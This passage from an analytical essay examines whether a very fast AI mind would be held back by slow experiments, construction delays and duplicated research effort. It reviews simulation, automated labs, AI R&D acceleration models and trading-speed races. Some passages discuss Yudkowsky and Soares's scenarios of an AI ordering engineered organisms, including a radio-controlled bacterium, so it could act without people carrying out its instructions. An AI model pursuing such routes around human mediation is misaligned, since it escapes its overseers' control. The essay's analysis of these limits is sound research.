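They add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. But the first atomic clock good enough to keep standard time dates from 1955, and the first satellite from 1957. A physicist in 1915 would have had to develop both before starting the test.

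A designer can also skip a test by preparing for every likely result. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the makers of GPS satellites did this by programming the satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. They suggest that a fast mind could take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever one is right. This is a good plan when there are few possibilities. If a device depends on 20 unknowns with two possible values each, it has to work under about a million combinations.

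### Simulation

A mind may be able to do much of its trial and error inside a computer. In 2018 OpenAI trained a program to turn a block to a requested orientation in a robot hand. The program practised only in simulation, where it got about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours. In simulation it typically managed 50 successful turns in a row, the most the test allowed, but on the real hand its median was 13.

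The engineers could measure that gap quickly because each attempt took only minutes. If a drug has to be safe for ten years, it could take ten years to find out how wrong the simulation was. Simulation therefore saves the most time on things people can also test quickly.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect high-quality simulations to replace many physical experiments in fields such as materials science, robotics and synthetic biology. They also think AI researchers could learn more from existing data. Replacing experiments with simulations is plausible where people already know the underlying rules well, but a fast mind still has to wait for a simulator to run, as it does for a compiler.

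Some simulations are also far slower than the things they describe. Anton 3, a supercomputer D. E. Shaw Research built specifically to simulate molecules, can simulate about 20 microseconds of molecular motion in a morning. If the morning lasts four hours, the simulation runs about 700 million times slower than the real molecules move. At that rate, simulating a three-day test on cells would take about six million years, and the machine can't hold a whole cell anyway.

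A fast mind would need a shortcut, such as AlphaFold's method for predicting protein shapes. The mind might find many shortcuts, but checking one for a new kind of problem usually requires new measurements.

### Measuring something quicker

Another approach is to replace a slow measurement with a faster one. To find out whether a plastic part will last ten years, engineers can heat it. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 °C increase in temperature, so a part kept 60 °C above its normal temperature ages about 64 times faster, or ten years in about two months. The test is only useful if heat causes the same kind of damage as time. If the plastic softens at the higher temperature, the part may fail in a way it never would in normal use.

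Quick tests can also be less reliable than slow ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making up for this by running many in parallel. If a test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. This assumes that the tests err independently. If they all share a fault, running more of them only makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

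Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these are a sign of higher risk of sudden death. It is much quicker to see whether a drug steadies the heartbeat than whether patients live longer. In the late 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial measured survival in patients whose heartbeats the drugs had been shown to steady, and found a danger that more heartbeat measurements would not have revealed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

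Once slow trials have shown that a quick measurement is reliable, researchers can use it for later drugs of the same kind. A fast mind could use all the measurements that people have already checked, and might choose among them better than people do. But these measurements would help least with treatments unlike any earlier ones, which are the kind people usually imagine a fast mind inventing.

### Automated laboratories

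Robots can shorten each round by removing the delays that people add. A laboratory that runs all 168 hours of the week does 4.2 times as much as one that runs for 40, and a result that arrives on Friday evening doesn't have to wait until Monday.

Better equipment can also collect more data from each experiment. In 2025 chemists at North Carolina State University described an automated laboratory that keeps changing the mixture flowing through it and takes a measurement every half-second. Earlier systems measured each reaction only after it finished. The new one collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. The extra data may reduce the number of rounds of experiments a project needs, but each reaction still takes as long as before.

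Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of people speeding up a large piece of research. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, and it took 13. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment. Even if "most" means just over half, they worked at least five times faster in those two years than in the previous eleven. The project finished only two years early because the better methods came late. A fast mind might have designed them much sooner, but it would still have had to get the machines built and working.

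Their most ambitious idea is that an AI could order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory. The AI might even design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI could give it instructions without waiting for people to carry them out. They offer this as something a clever mind might try, and give no example of a bacterium that works this way.

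Cells, however, grow at their own pace. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in less than ten minutes. At ten minutes per doubling, one cell could become about a gram of bacteria in under seven hours, with enough food and space. This is extremely fast by the standards of drug manufacturing, but to a mind that thinks a million times faster, it would feel like about 760 years. If the first design doesn't work, the mind has to start again with another.

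A better thinker can also make better use of each slow experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing their results. People already do a little of this with space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers spend a long time getting a probe exactly right because they can't easily send another, and that they give it general-purpose instruments so that scientists can try new ideas from Earth. Such planning reduces the number of missions needed, but not the time a probe takes to reach Jupiter.

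### Smaller machines

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would find a human-sized body almost useless, since a one-second movement of the arm would take more than eleven subjective days. A smaller body would respond faster. The engineer Eric Drexler used a simple rule about size and speed in his work on molecular machines, and Hanson used it to work out what bodies would suit brain emulations running at different speeds. The rule is that the natural time for a movement shrinks roughly in proportion to length:

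movement time ∝ length

The stress in a swinging arm depends on the material's density and the square of the tip's speed, but not on the arm's length. A short arm can therefore move its tip as fast as a long one without breaking, and it has less far to go. If the arm is a thousand times shorter, the same swing takes a thousandth of the time. This also answers part of the objection from Critch's reader about the energy needed for fast movement. The small arm moves no faster in metres per second, so it doesn't need more energy per gram.

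By this rule, a body matched to a mind with speedup factor s is s times shorter than a human one. The table starts from a person 1.7 metres tall.

| Speedup factor (s) | Length of a matching body | Something of similar size | Time for a movement that takes a person one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 millimetres | A flea | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 micrometres | A bacterium | 1 microsecond |
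| 1,000,000,000 | 1.7 nanometres | The width of a DNA molecule | 1 nanosecond |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1.7 picometres | About a sixtieth of the width of a hydrogen atom | 1 picosecond |

No machine made of atoms can move fast enough to keep up with a mind that thinks a trillion times faster than ours. A mind that thinks a million times faster could have a body that keeps up, but the mind wouldn't fit inside it. It would have to control the body from nearby, which is possible because light travels 300 metres in a microsecond.

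The rule limits how fast small parts can move without breaking, but other factors may hold them to much lower speeds. A bacterium in water swims about ten times its own length in a second, while a walking person covers a little less than one body length. The bacterium is about a million times shorter but only ten or twenty times faster by this measure, mainly because water acts like a very thick fluid at that scale. A tiny machine in a vacuum could move far faster.

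Small machines are also best at small jobs. At one metre a second, a micrometre-sized robot takes five seconds to cross a five-metre room, which is 58 subjective days for a mind that thinks a million times faster. A smaller robot doesn't make a cell divide sooner either. But shrinking the equipment may shorten L by a large factor if the task is to assemble something tiny or to do thousands of small mechanical tests.

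The same idea could apply to factories. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), an engineer argued that most industrial processes run N times faster if everything is N times smaller, with exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. He started with a machine shop that could copy itself in about a year. Running it day and night, using less durable equipment and making everything five times smaller would reduce this to about five weeks, with the largest gain coming from the smaller size. The miniature factories could later build full-sized ones. This is a rough design on paper, and he found that different parts of construction scale very differently with size.

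### Building fast equipment with slow equipment

Before a fast mind can use a laboratory of tiny, tireless machines, someone has to build it, and at first only ordinary equipment is available. Suppose the first generation of faster equipment takes a year to build, and each later generation takes a tenth as long as the one before. The total time is

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 1.11 years

no matter how many generations there are. The first generation takes nine-tenths of the time. If it takes ten years instead of one, the whole series takes 11.1 years. A forecast of how soon the world could start answering quickly therefore depends mostly on the first step, which is also the one that gains least from the new equipment.

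*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) gives some idea of how long that step could take with today's industry. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but specialised equipment can take more than a year. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, while most factories take one to two years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote the series to estimate how fast the whole economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He used American government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how quickly factories, power stations and machines could make more of themselves if the supply of workers no longer depended on the number of people. He found that output could double about once a year with existing production methods. Part 3 allows for methods better suited to robots, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner,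 and shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

The economy couldn't start growing at that rate immediately, because it makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools needed to build more robots are also scarce (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) calculates the fastest transition that wouldn't lower anyone's standard of living. Output of machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity output would take 4.3 years to double at today's working hours, or 2.4 years if all equipment ran day and night, because power stations need so much equipment. Construction delays and some growth in consumption would raise the 2.4 years to between four and five. The next doubling would take about half as long.

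These estimates start from the day when AI and robots can replace all workers, and they assume no new technology, so they may be too long if fast minds invent better machines. A fast mind doesn't need twice the world's electricity to run its first quick experiments, so for that purpose the weeks or months needed for machinery are a better guide than the four years needed for electricity. The four-year estimate matters more for transforming medicine, transport or energy for everyone.

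#### Why delays matter more as machines improve

Construction delays are a minor problem for an economy that doubles every few decades, but they become very important when growth is fast. Part 3 shows this with a simple model. Suppose each unit of equipment can make a units of new equipment a year, and new equipment enters use after a delay of d years. The growth rate G then satisfies

G = a × e^(−G × d)

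The last term appears because the equipment entering use today comes from the smaller economy of d years ago. G is close to a when d is short, but rises only with the logarithm of a when d is long compared with the time an economy needs to double.

The table applies the formula to a delay of six months.

| Units of new equipment made by each unit in a year (a) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
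|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 1,000 | 6.1 hours | 27 days |
| 1,000,000 | 22 seconds | 12 days |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 22 microseconds | 5 days |

With the delay, machines a trillion times more productive make the economy grow only about 67 times faster. In the lower rows, halving the delay nearly halves the doubling time, which shortens it more than another thousand-fold rise in productivity would. A fast mind would therefore do better to work on shortening the delays.

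Binder expects robots to build much faster than people, but Part 3 lists some delays he doesn't think they can remove. Concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and living things have to grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* adds that, with current technology, power generation is the slowest part of industry to copy itself, because a power plant has to run for some time to produce as much energy as it takes to replace it. These limits apply to particular materials and designs, so a clever engineer may avoid some of them, for example by building with steel instead of concrete.

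Computer chips are harder to avoid. One reader of Part 1 thought that factories for the most advanced chips could easily be the main bottleneck, because they are so complex and take so long to build. Binder replied that making chips takes only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that society could make up for long delays by building more factories at once. Doing so would eventually increase the number of chips, but it wouldn't get the first new factory running any sooner.

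#### Copying nature

Living things show that machines can copy themselves much faster than any factory does. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than two days. They argue that industry might eventually double in days or weeks if people could build useful robots that reproduce as quickly as fruit flies. One gram of something that doubled every two days would become a million tonnes in about 80 days, given enough energy and raw materials.

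A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the same subject, suggested how this might work. An AI could breed vast numbers of small, fast-growing organisms and have them merge into larger biological robots, as a caterpillar's body is rebuilt into a butterfly's. The robots would then build ordinary factories and mines. Duckweed shows that the growth rate is possible, but it only makes copies of itself. No one knows how many rounds of experiments it would take to design an organism that builds a factory, and the experiments would have to come before the 80 days of growth.

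### Days, years or decades?

The two-day route to nanotechnology that Kelly mocked uses proteins ordered from existing laboratories, so it doesn't have to wait for a new factory. But the designs have to work almost immediately. If we assume that each order takes a week and the AI succeeds on its eleventh attempt, it needs 11 weeks, however fast it thinks between deliveries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, with mathematics and computer science moving fastest and particle physics and drug development lagging. Amodei, too, expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles eventually. But MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that progress speeds up far less than research effort grows. In their simple model, making progress ten times faster takes roughly a thousand-fold increase in research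 effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

Kelly's view that readers needn't expect a Singularity in their lifetime implies that it is decades away. That would require most of the shortcuts in this section to fail or take a very long time to develop, and he doesn't show that they would. Slow regulation could have a similar effect even if the technology worked. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very rapid economic growth, finds such growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but cautions against high confidence in it. It leaves physical bottlenecks and the strength of regulation as open questions.

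Much of the disagreement is about how often a fast mind's design for a new machine, drug or organism would work the first time it is built. Such a mind might have its first fast laboratory within months if the first attempt works, but it will wait a decade if it needs ten attempts and each takes a year.

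## Is one fast mind worth more than many slower ones?

A year-long experiment takes a thousand minds just as long as it takes one, so using many minds doesn't avoid the waits that hold up a fast one. A million minds at ordinary speed do as much thinking in a year as one mind running a million times faster, but between waits the two may achieve very different amounts because their thinking is organised differently.

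### Taking turns

A mind ten times faster than a person can finish a ten-person team's daily work in one day by doing each member's share in turn. Ten ordinary people can't imitate the fast mind, because they have to split the work into independent parts and then explain their results to each other. *Superintelligence 5* therefore argues that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. In one of its examples, a person sped up ten times finds a fact online about ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.

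The difference is easy to calculate for a project that consists only of thinking. Let W be the total thinking it needs, and D the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, both in years at human speed. N minds at ordinary speed need at least W/N years or D years, whichever is longer. One mind that is N times faster needs only W/N years. If W is 1,000 and D is 50, a thousand people need at least 50 years, while one mind a thousand times faster needs one year. The thousand people can match it only if D is a year or less and coordinating their work takes no time.

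### Discoveries that come one after another

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that much of science and technology consists of long chains like this. He says that what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is mostly time, meaning the chance for events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before anyone had discovered electricity.

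One of Yudkowsky's examples is the chip maker Intel, which spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research and development. Intel could have doubled its research staff, at great expense, to try to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, but it didn't. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its best future results to depend on discoveries it had yet to make. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that twice the staff would have brought new chips somewhat sooner, but not soon enough to pay for the extra salaries.

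He also points to laboratories that close at night. If work stops when the researchers sleep, he argues, their thinking must limit progress more than their instruments do. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. Doubling the speed of all astronomers might therefore achieve little, because they would have no more telescope time. Mathematics, at the other extreme, is limited almost entirely by thinking speed.

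This is good evidence that faster researchers would help most laboratories, but only up to a point. If researchers need equipment time in proportion to their thinking speed, a laboratory that now runs 40 hours a week could keep up with a 4.2-fold speedup by running around the clock. Beyond that, it would be in the astronomers' position until it bought more instruments or found a way to use them less.

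Yudkowsky is more cautious about speed than this argument might suggest. He once expected ever faster chips to drive an explosion in machine intelligence. By 2013 he thought better algorithms and additional hardware would matter more, partly because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004. He still expected extremely fast thinking to arrive eventually.

### How well do crowds of people think?

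Yudkowsky also argues that groups of people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed their moves and chose them by majority vote. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. The crowd played far better than its best individual members would have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that Kasparov was reading the crowd's discussion forum, which makes the game weaker evidence. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than Kasparov, so the game doesn't show how 5,000 players of his strength would have done.

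He thinks science has the same problem, and that an extra decade is worth much more to a field than extra scientists. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* tried to measure this with four lists of important advances. The commenter estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. On those figures, adding scientists barely increased the rate of advances.

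But discoveries may also have become harder to make. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments were simple enough for many people to do. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers and wiring them up without a short circuit. The commenter doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep up its present pace, which should be possible if the counts mean that extra scientists add nothing.

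Some of the difficulties of large groups come from human limits. Every scientist needs years of education, and scientists can share ideas only by speaking or writing. Copies of an AI would start with the same skills and might be able to share what they had worked out without putting it into words. Yudkowsky therefore warns against assuming that an AI spread over more hardware would scale as badly as a human profession.

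### Where several minds do better

*Superintelligence 5* mentions one possible exception to its rule that a fast mind can match any group. People in a group know different things and approach problems differently. The paper answers that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

That works only if the mind can think of them. Suppose one researcher in ten would notice a certain flaw in a theory. A team of 20 researchers chosen at random has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one who would. A single mind outside that tenth may miss the flaw however many times it reads the theory. Twenty copies of it would miss the flaw too, so this is an argument for a varied team, not for many identical minds.

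A fast mind also has to wait for slower critics. If someone at ordinary speed spends an hour reading its latest argument, a mind running a million times faster waits 114 subjective years for the comments. Another fast mind with different training would be a better critic. Running both on the same chips might halve the speed of each, but that could easily be worth it if the first mind would otherwise spend centuries of subjective time on a mistake.

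Some work can be split into independent parts. A thousand translators can translate a thousand books as quickly as one translator working a thousand times faster, so the choice depends on cost. Many slower minds may well be cheaper, because the chips that run AI models work most efficiently when they process many conversations at once.

### A formula for duplicated effort

Most research lies somewhere between a single chain of steps and a stack of unrelated books. Growth economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1, since people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work. They call this the "stepping on toes" effect. If speed counts in full, the formula for a group of minds is

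effective labour = s × N^a

where N is the number of minds, s is the speedup factor of each, and a measures how little they duplicate. With a = 1 there is no duplication, and with a = 0 extra minds add nothing. The table applies the formula to three ways of organising 900 subjective years of thinking in each calendar year.

| Organisation | a = 1 | a = 0.75 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
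| 1 mind at 900 times human speed | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 30 minds at 30 times human speed | 900 | 385 | 164 | 83 |
| 900 minds at human speed | 900 | 164 | 30 | 8 |

The unit is one mind working at human speed. With a = 0.5, the fast mind is worth 30 times as much as the 900 slow ones combined.

This greatly affects estimates of how much AI research a company could do. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. That is 5,000 times an assumed human staff of 4,000. If all the extra labour came from more minds at human speed, it would count as 595 times as much with a = 0.75, 71 times with a = 0.5, and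 13 times with a = 0.3.

The formula measures thinking, not results, so the limits from slow experiments and scarce computing power still apply. It also can't be right for very large N. With a = 0.5, a trillion ordinary minds would match one mind that thinks a million times faster on any project, but no number of minds can speed up a project that is a single chain of thoughts. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about growth models in general. Economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year, but the models give impossible answers for unlimited labour, partly because people have to solve some problems in sequence.

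### What is the right value of a?

Researchers use very different values, with little evidence for any of them.

| Where the value comes from | a |
|---|---|
| A comparison of inputs and results in three areas of AI research | 1.40 |
| A standard assumption in growth economics | 0.75 |
| Forethought's model of AI research | 0.6 |
| A pessimistic value said to come from studies of software engineering | 0.4 |

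*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 0.75. Its model of technological progress also has a second number, β (beta), which measures how quickly discoveries get harder as technology advances:

growth rate of technology ∝ N^a ÷ (level of technology)^β

For technology to grow at a steady rate while the number of researchers rises, the two effects have to balance. The growth rate of the research workforce divided by the growth rate of technology then equals β/a. Economists can measure both growth rates, but they can calculate only β/a from them. For the American economy from 1930 to 2015, this ratio was about 3.1, which fits a = 1 with β = 3.1 as well as it fits a = 0.75 with β = 2.3. Economists therefore can't tell from steady growth how much of the slowdown comes from people duplicating work and how much from harder problems. The commenters on *Superintelligence 5* were arguing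 about the same question.

Better data on AI research would only partly solve this. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the returns to research from the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the growth of research effort, so they too get a ratio. They would like AI companies to publish staff figures broken down by seniority and type of work, because their only staffing data is an estimate that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to three-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

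The value of 1.40 for a is the average of estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If so, 900 ordinary minds would accomplish about 13,700 times as much as one, far more than a single mind working 900 times faster. But a fast mind can do each group member's work in turn, so a shouldn't exceed 1 unless the group gains something from its variety. More probably, the estimate includes the effect of something else growing at the same time. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew enormously in those years and may account for some of what looks like better software. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting authors on published papers, which only roughly measures how much work people did.

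### If slower researchers would be a disaster

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to estimate the value of fast AI researchers without choosing a formula, by asking readers to compare three imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, SlowCorp has fewer people and much less time, and AutomatedCorp has AI researchers that think 50 times faster than people.

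| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company's staff after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips (a common AI chip) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

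AutomatedCorp's researchers experience its 50 years in one calendar year. NormalCorp's 10 million chips would seem 50 times slower to them, so the table lists only 200,000 for AutomatedCorp. All three companies therefore have the same total computing power for experiments and differ only in the people or AIs who use it.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. They then argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least as much as moving to SlowCorp slows it, so AutomatedCorp would make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better, has to explain why the benefits of faster thinking would drop off exactly at human speed.

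They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To the aliens, a company like NormalCorp would seem futuristic, with incredibly fast researchers. If the aliens decided that more speed would barely help, they would be wrong by our own estimate of how badly SlowCorp would do. Humans may be making the same mistake about researchers who think faster than we do.

Greenblatt and Lifland chose the staff numbers to allow for more duplicated effort in larger groups, with a = 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and a = 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. Leaving aside differences in ability, the formula for duplicated effort gives similar increases in effective labour for the two steps, 154-fold in the first (50 × 5^0.7) and 162-fold in the second (50 × 50^0.3). A tenfold gain from 154 times the labour is a little less than the square root (12.4). Even the 20-fold guess is far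 below the linear claim, since AutomatedCorp has 50 times the speed, 50 times the staff and better researchers.

### Does the argument work in both directions?

Changes in labour of similar size need not have similar effects. Suppose that thinking and computing power are equally important and combine by the harmonic mean, as in the earlier example where scarce computing power limits the gain to a factor of two. SlowCorp would then achieve 1/78 as much as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would achieve not quite twice as much as NormalCorp. Someone who believed this could consistently expect SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp to do only modestly better.

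Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection, comparing research to growing wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. AI companies presumably divide their spending between people and chips so that they aren't badly short of either, which would put NormalCorp near the point where extra labour stops helping much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten million-fold in the roughly 12 years before they wrote, and research kept advancing throughout. They add that companies can't hire employees who think much faster at any price, so present spending doesn't show what such employees would be worth.

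Some readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump* were not convinced. One pointed out that AI companies built their methods gradually around the staff and chips they had, whereas SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and only a week to use them, which is less time than it normally takes to train a large model. If AI research had always worked under such conditions, people would have developed faster training methods and automated much more of the routine work. The reader thought this better-adapted SlowCorp would still be slower than a real company, but could not guess by how much. The objection weakens the argument because much of SlowCorp's trouble may come from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp would have decades of subjective time to adapt.

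Another reader objected that the real limit may be the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, as in the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. That number hasn't grown ten million-fold, so we could learn little from Greenblatt and Lifland's historical evidence about what happens when thinking becomes plentiful but large experiments don't.

A defender of the argument replied that a company could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments close to that size. AutomatedCorp might give up a factor of a thousand in the size of its largest training run, and would lose about four years of progress in algorithms by doing so. The objector asked whether anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Models of that size may have been too weak to show that the idea worked. The AI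 researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were also unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones, since some algorithms work well only at large scale.

The thought experiment also assumes that AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers are varied enough to find the best ideas. One commenter feared that a thousand AI research groups would have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold acceleration more likely than a 20-fold one. Another expected the main benefit to be more time to think between experiments, but guessed that the extra time would bring steeply diminishing returns. Much of the skill of choosing good experiments comes from seeing the results of earlier ones.

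The argument is still useful against anyone who feels sure, without a particular reason, that faster AI researchers would make little difference. But it doesn't support a figure of 20, or even 10, for someone who has a reason, such as a shortage of large experiments.

### Forethought's model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) gives separate weights to thinking speed and the number of minds. Its model begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times faster. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, with the same computing power for experiments.

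They assume that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of effective labour, and they set a at 0.6. (They say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for this value.) The two changes then contribute

- 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 2.8 from having 30 times as many minds
- 30^0.5 = 5.5 from each mind being 30 times faster

Together they make progress about 15 times faster. By the same formula, replacing each researcher with 900 AIs at human speed would make progress only 7.7 times faster, and replacing each with a single AI 900 times faster would make it 30 times faster.

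Speed counts for about twice as much as numbers in the calculation, but that result depends on the assumed 0.6. The calculation also assumes that labour can make up for scarce computing power without limit. Davidson and Houlden therefore compare its result with other estimates. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a 10-fold acceleration in software progress when asked directly, and a 28-fold acceleration when asked about each source of improvement separately. Another calculation, based on how much researchers thought less computing power would slow them down, gives 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements by then.

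After that initial jump, the AIs improve the software they run on, which provides still more research labour. Progress speeds up if software doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, and slows down if it doubles less than once. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value of 1.4 doublings for computer vision, make five rough adjustments that take it as high as 4, and end at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that software eventually reaches a limit. Their simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happens in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years does. They think a 30-fold acceleration over a whole year would require a new approach to AI.

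After the initial jump, the model no longer treats speed separately and converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra copies. With a = 0.6, doubling the speed of every mind has the same effect as having 3.2 times as many of them, so the conversion matters if software improvements mostly make AIs faster. Tadepalli instead divides improvements into those that let a company run more AI researchers and those that make each one more capable. In his model, greater capability raises the ceiling on progress, but a fixed number of AI researchers still can't keep progress growing exponentially.

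The value of a also affects how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for a and 1.01 for β, and calculate that after full automation the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, if nothing else got in the way. But steady growth determines only the ratio of a to β, so an a of 0.6 and a β of 0.43 would fit it equally well. Progress would still accelerate with those values, but by the same method the tenfold increase would take about three years.

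## When is a small lead in speed worth more than its size?

Accomplishment usually grows less than proportionally with speed, but in a contest it can grow more. If the whole prize goes to whoever acts first, a mind slightly faster than its rival may win all of it.

### The shape of a race

Suppose two traders see the same news at the same moment, and the first to respond wins. The rival takes 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) to decide. A mind that decides r times faster takes 10/r, so its lead is

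lead = 10 × (1 − 1/r) microseconds

All other delays are equal, except for small random differences in how quickly the two messages get through. The table assumes these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one microsecond.

| Speed relative to the rival (r) | Lead in microseconds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | Almost zero |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
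| 1.1 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 1.25 | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 5 | 99.99997% |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | Almost 100% |

A mind that goes from 0.9 to 1.1 times its rival's speed becomes only 22 per cent faster but six times as likely to win. Going from twice the rival's speed to a thousand times adds almost nothing, because the lead can never exceed the 10 microseconds the rival takes to decide. Even an infinitely fast mind would lose that lead if its computer were 1.5 kilometres farther from the exchange, since light takes 10 microseconds to cover the extra distance there and back.

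A small lead in speed is worth more when there are more rivals. Six equally fast firms each win about a sixth of the races, so a small but reliable lead could multiply one firm's wins by six.

### Trading in millionths of a second

Races like this happen all day in stock markets. Trading firms post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a given price. When news changes what a share is worth, the old quotes are briefly wrong. The firms that posted them rush to cancel, while other firms rush to trade at the old price, which traders call "sniping". An exchange handles messages one at a time, so one firm always comes first, even if they all saw the news at the same moment.

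Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this rule makes tiny leads so valuable. They studied two investments that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The two prices move together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour, but not over a millisecond, so a fast trader can buy the one that hasn't caught up. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015), a summary of their work, reports that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders had become about 14 times faster at closing the gap, but the profit from each opportunity stayed the same.

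For high-frequency traders, speed was worth money only if they were faster than their competitors. In 2010 a company spent $300 million on a cable that cut the time for data to travel between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and some firms reportedly paid $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave links were faster, so the cable's users lost their lead even though it still took 13 milliseconds. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) notes that high-frequency traders prefer a link that is faster than everyone else's, even if it sometimes fails. Finance News Network's *High-Frequency Traders Chase Speed of Light* reports that firms are now exploring picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

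#### What the losing messages show

Ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed, so researchers can't see who lost a race, or even whether there was one. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) instead uses all of the messages, about 2.2 billion, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

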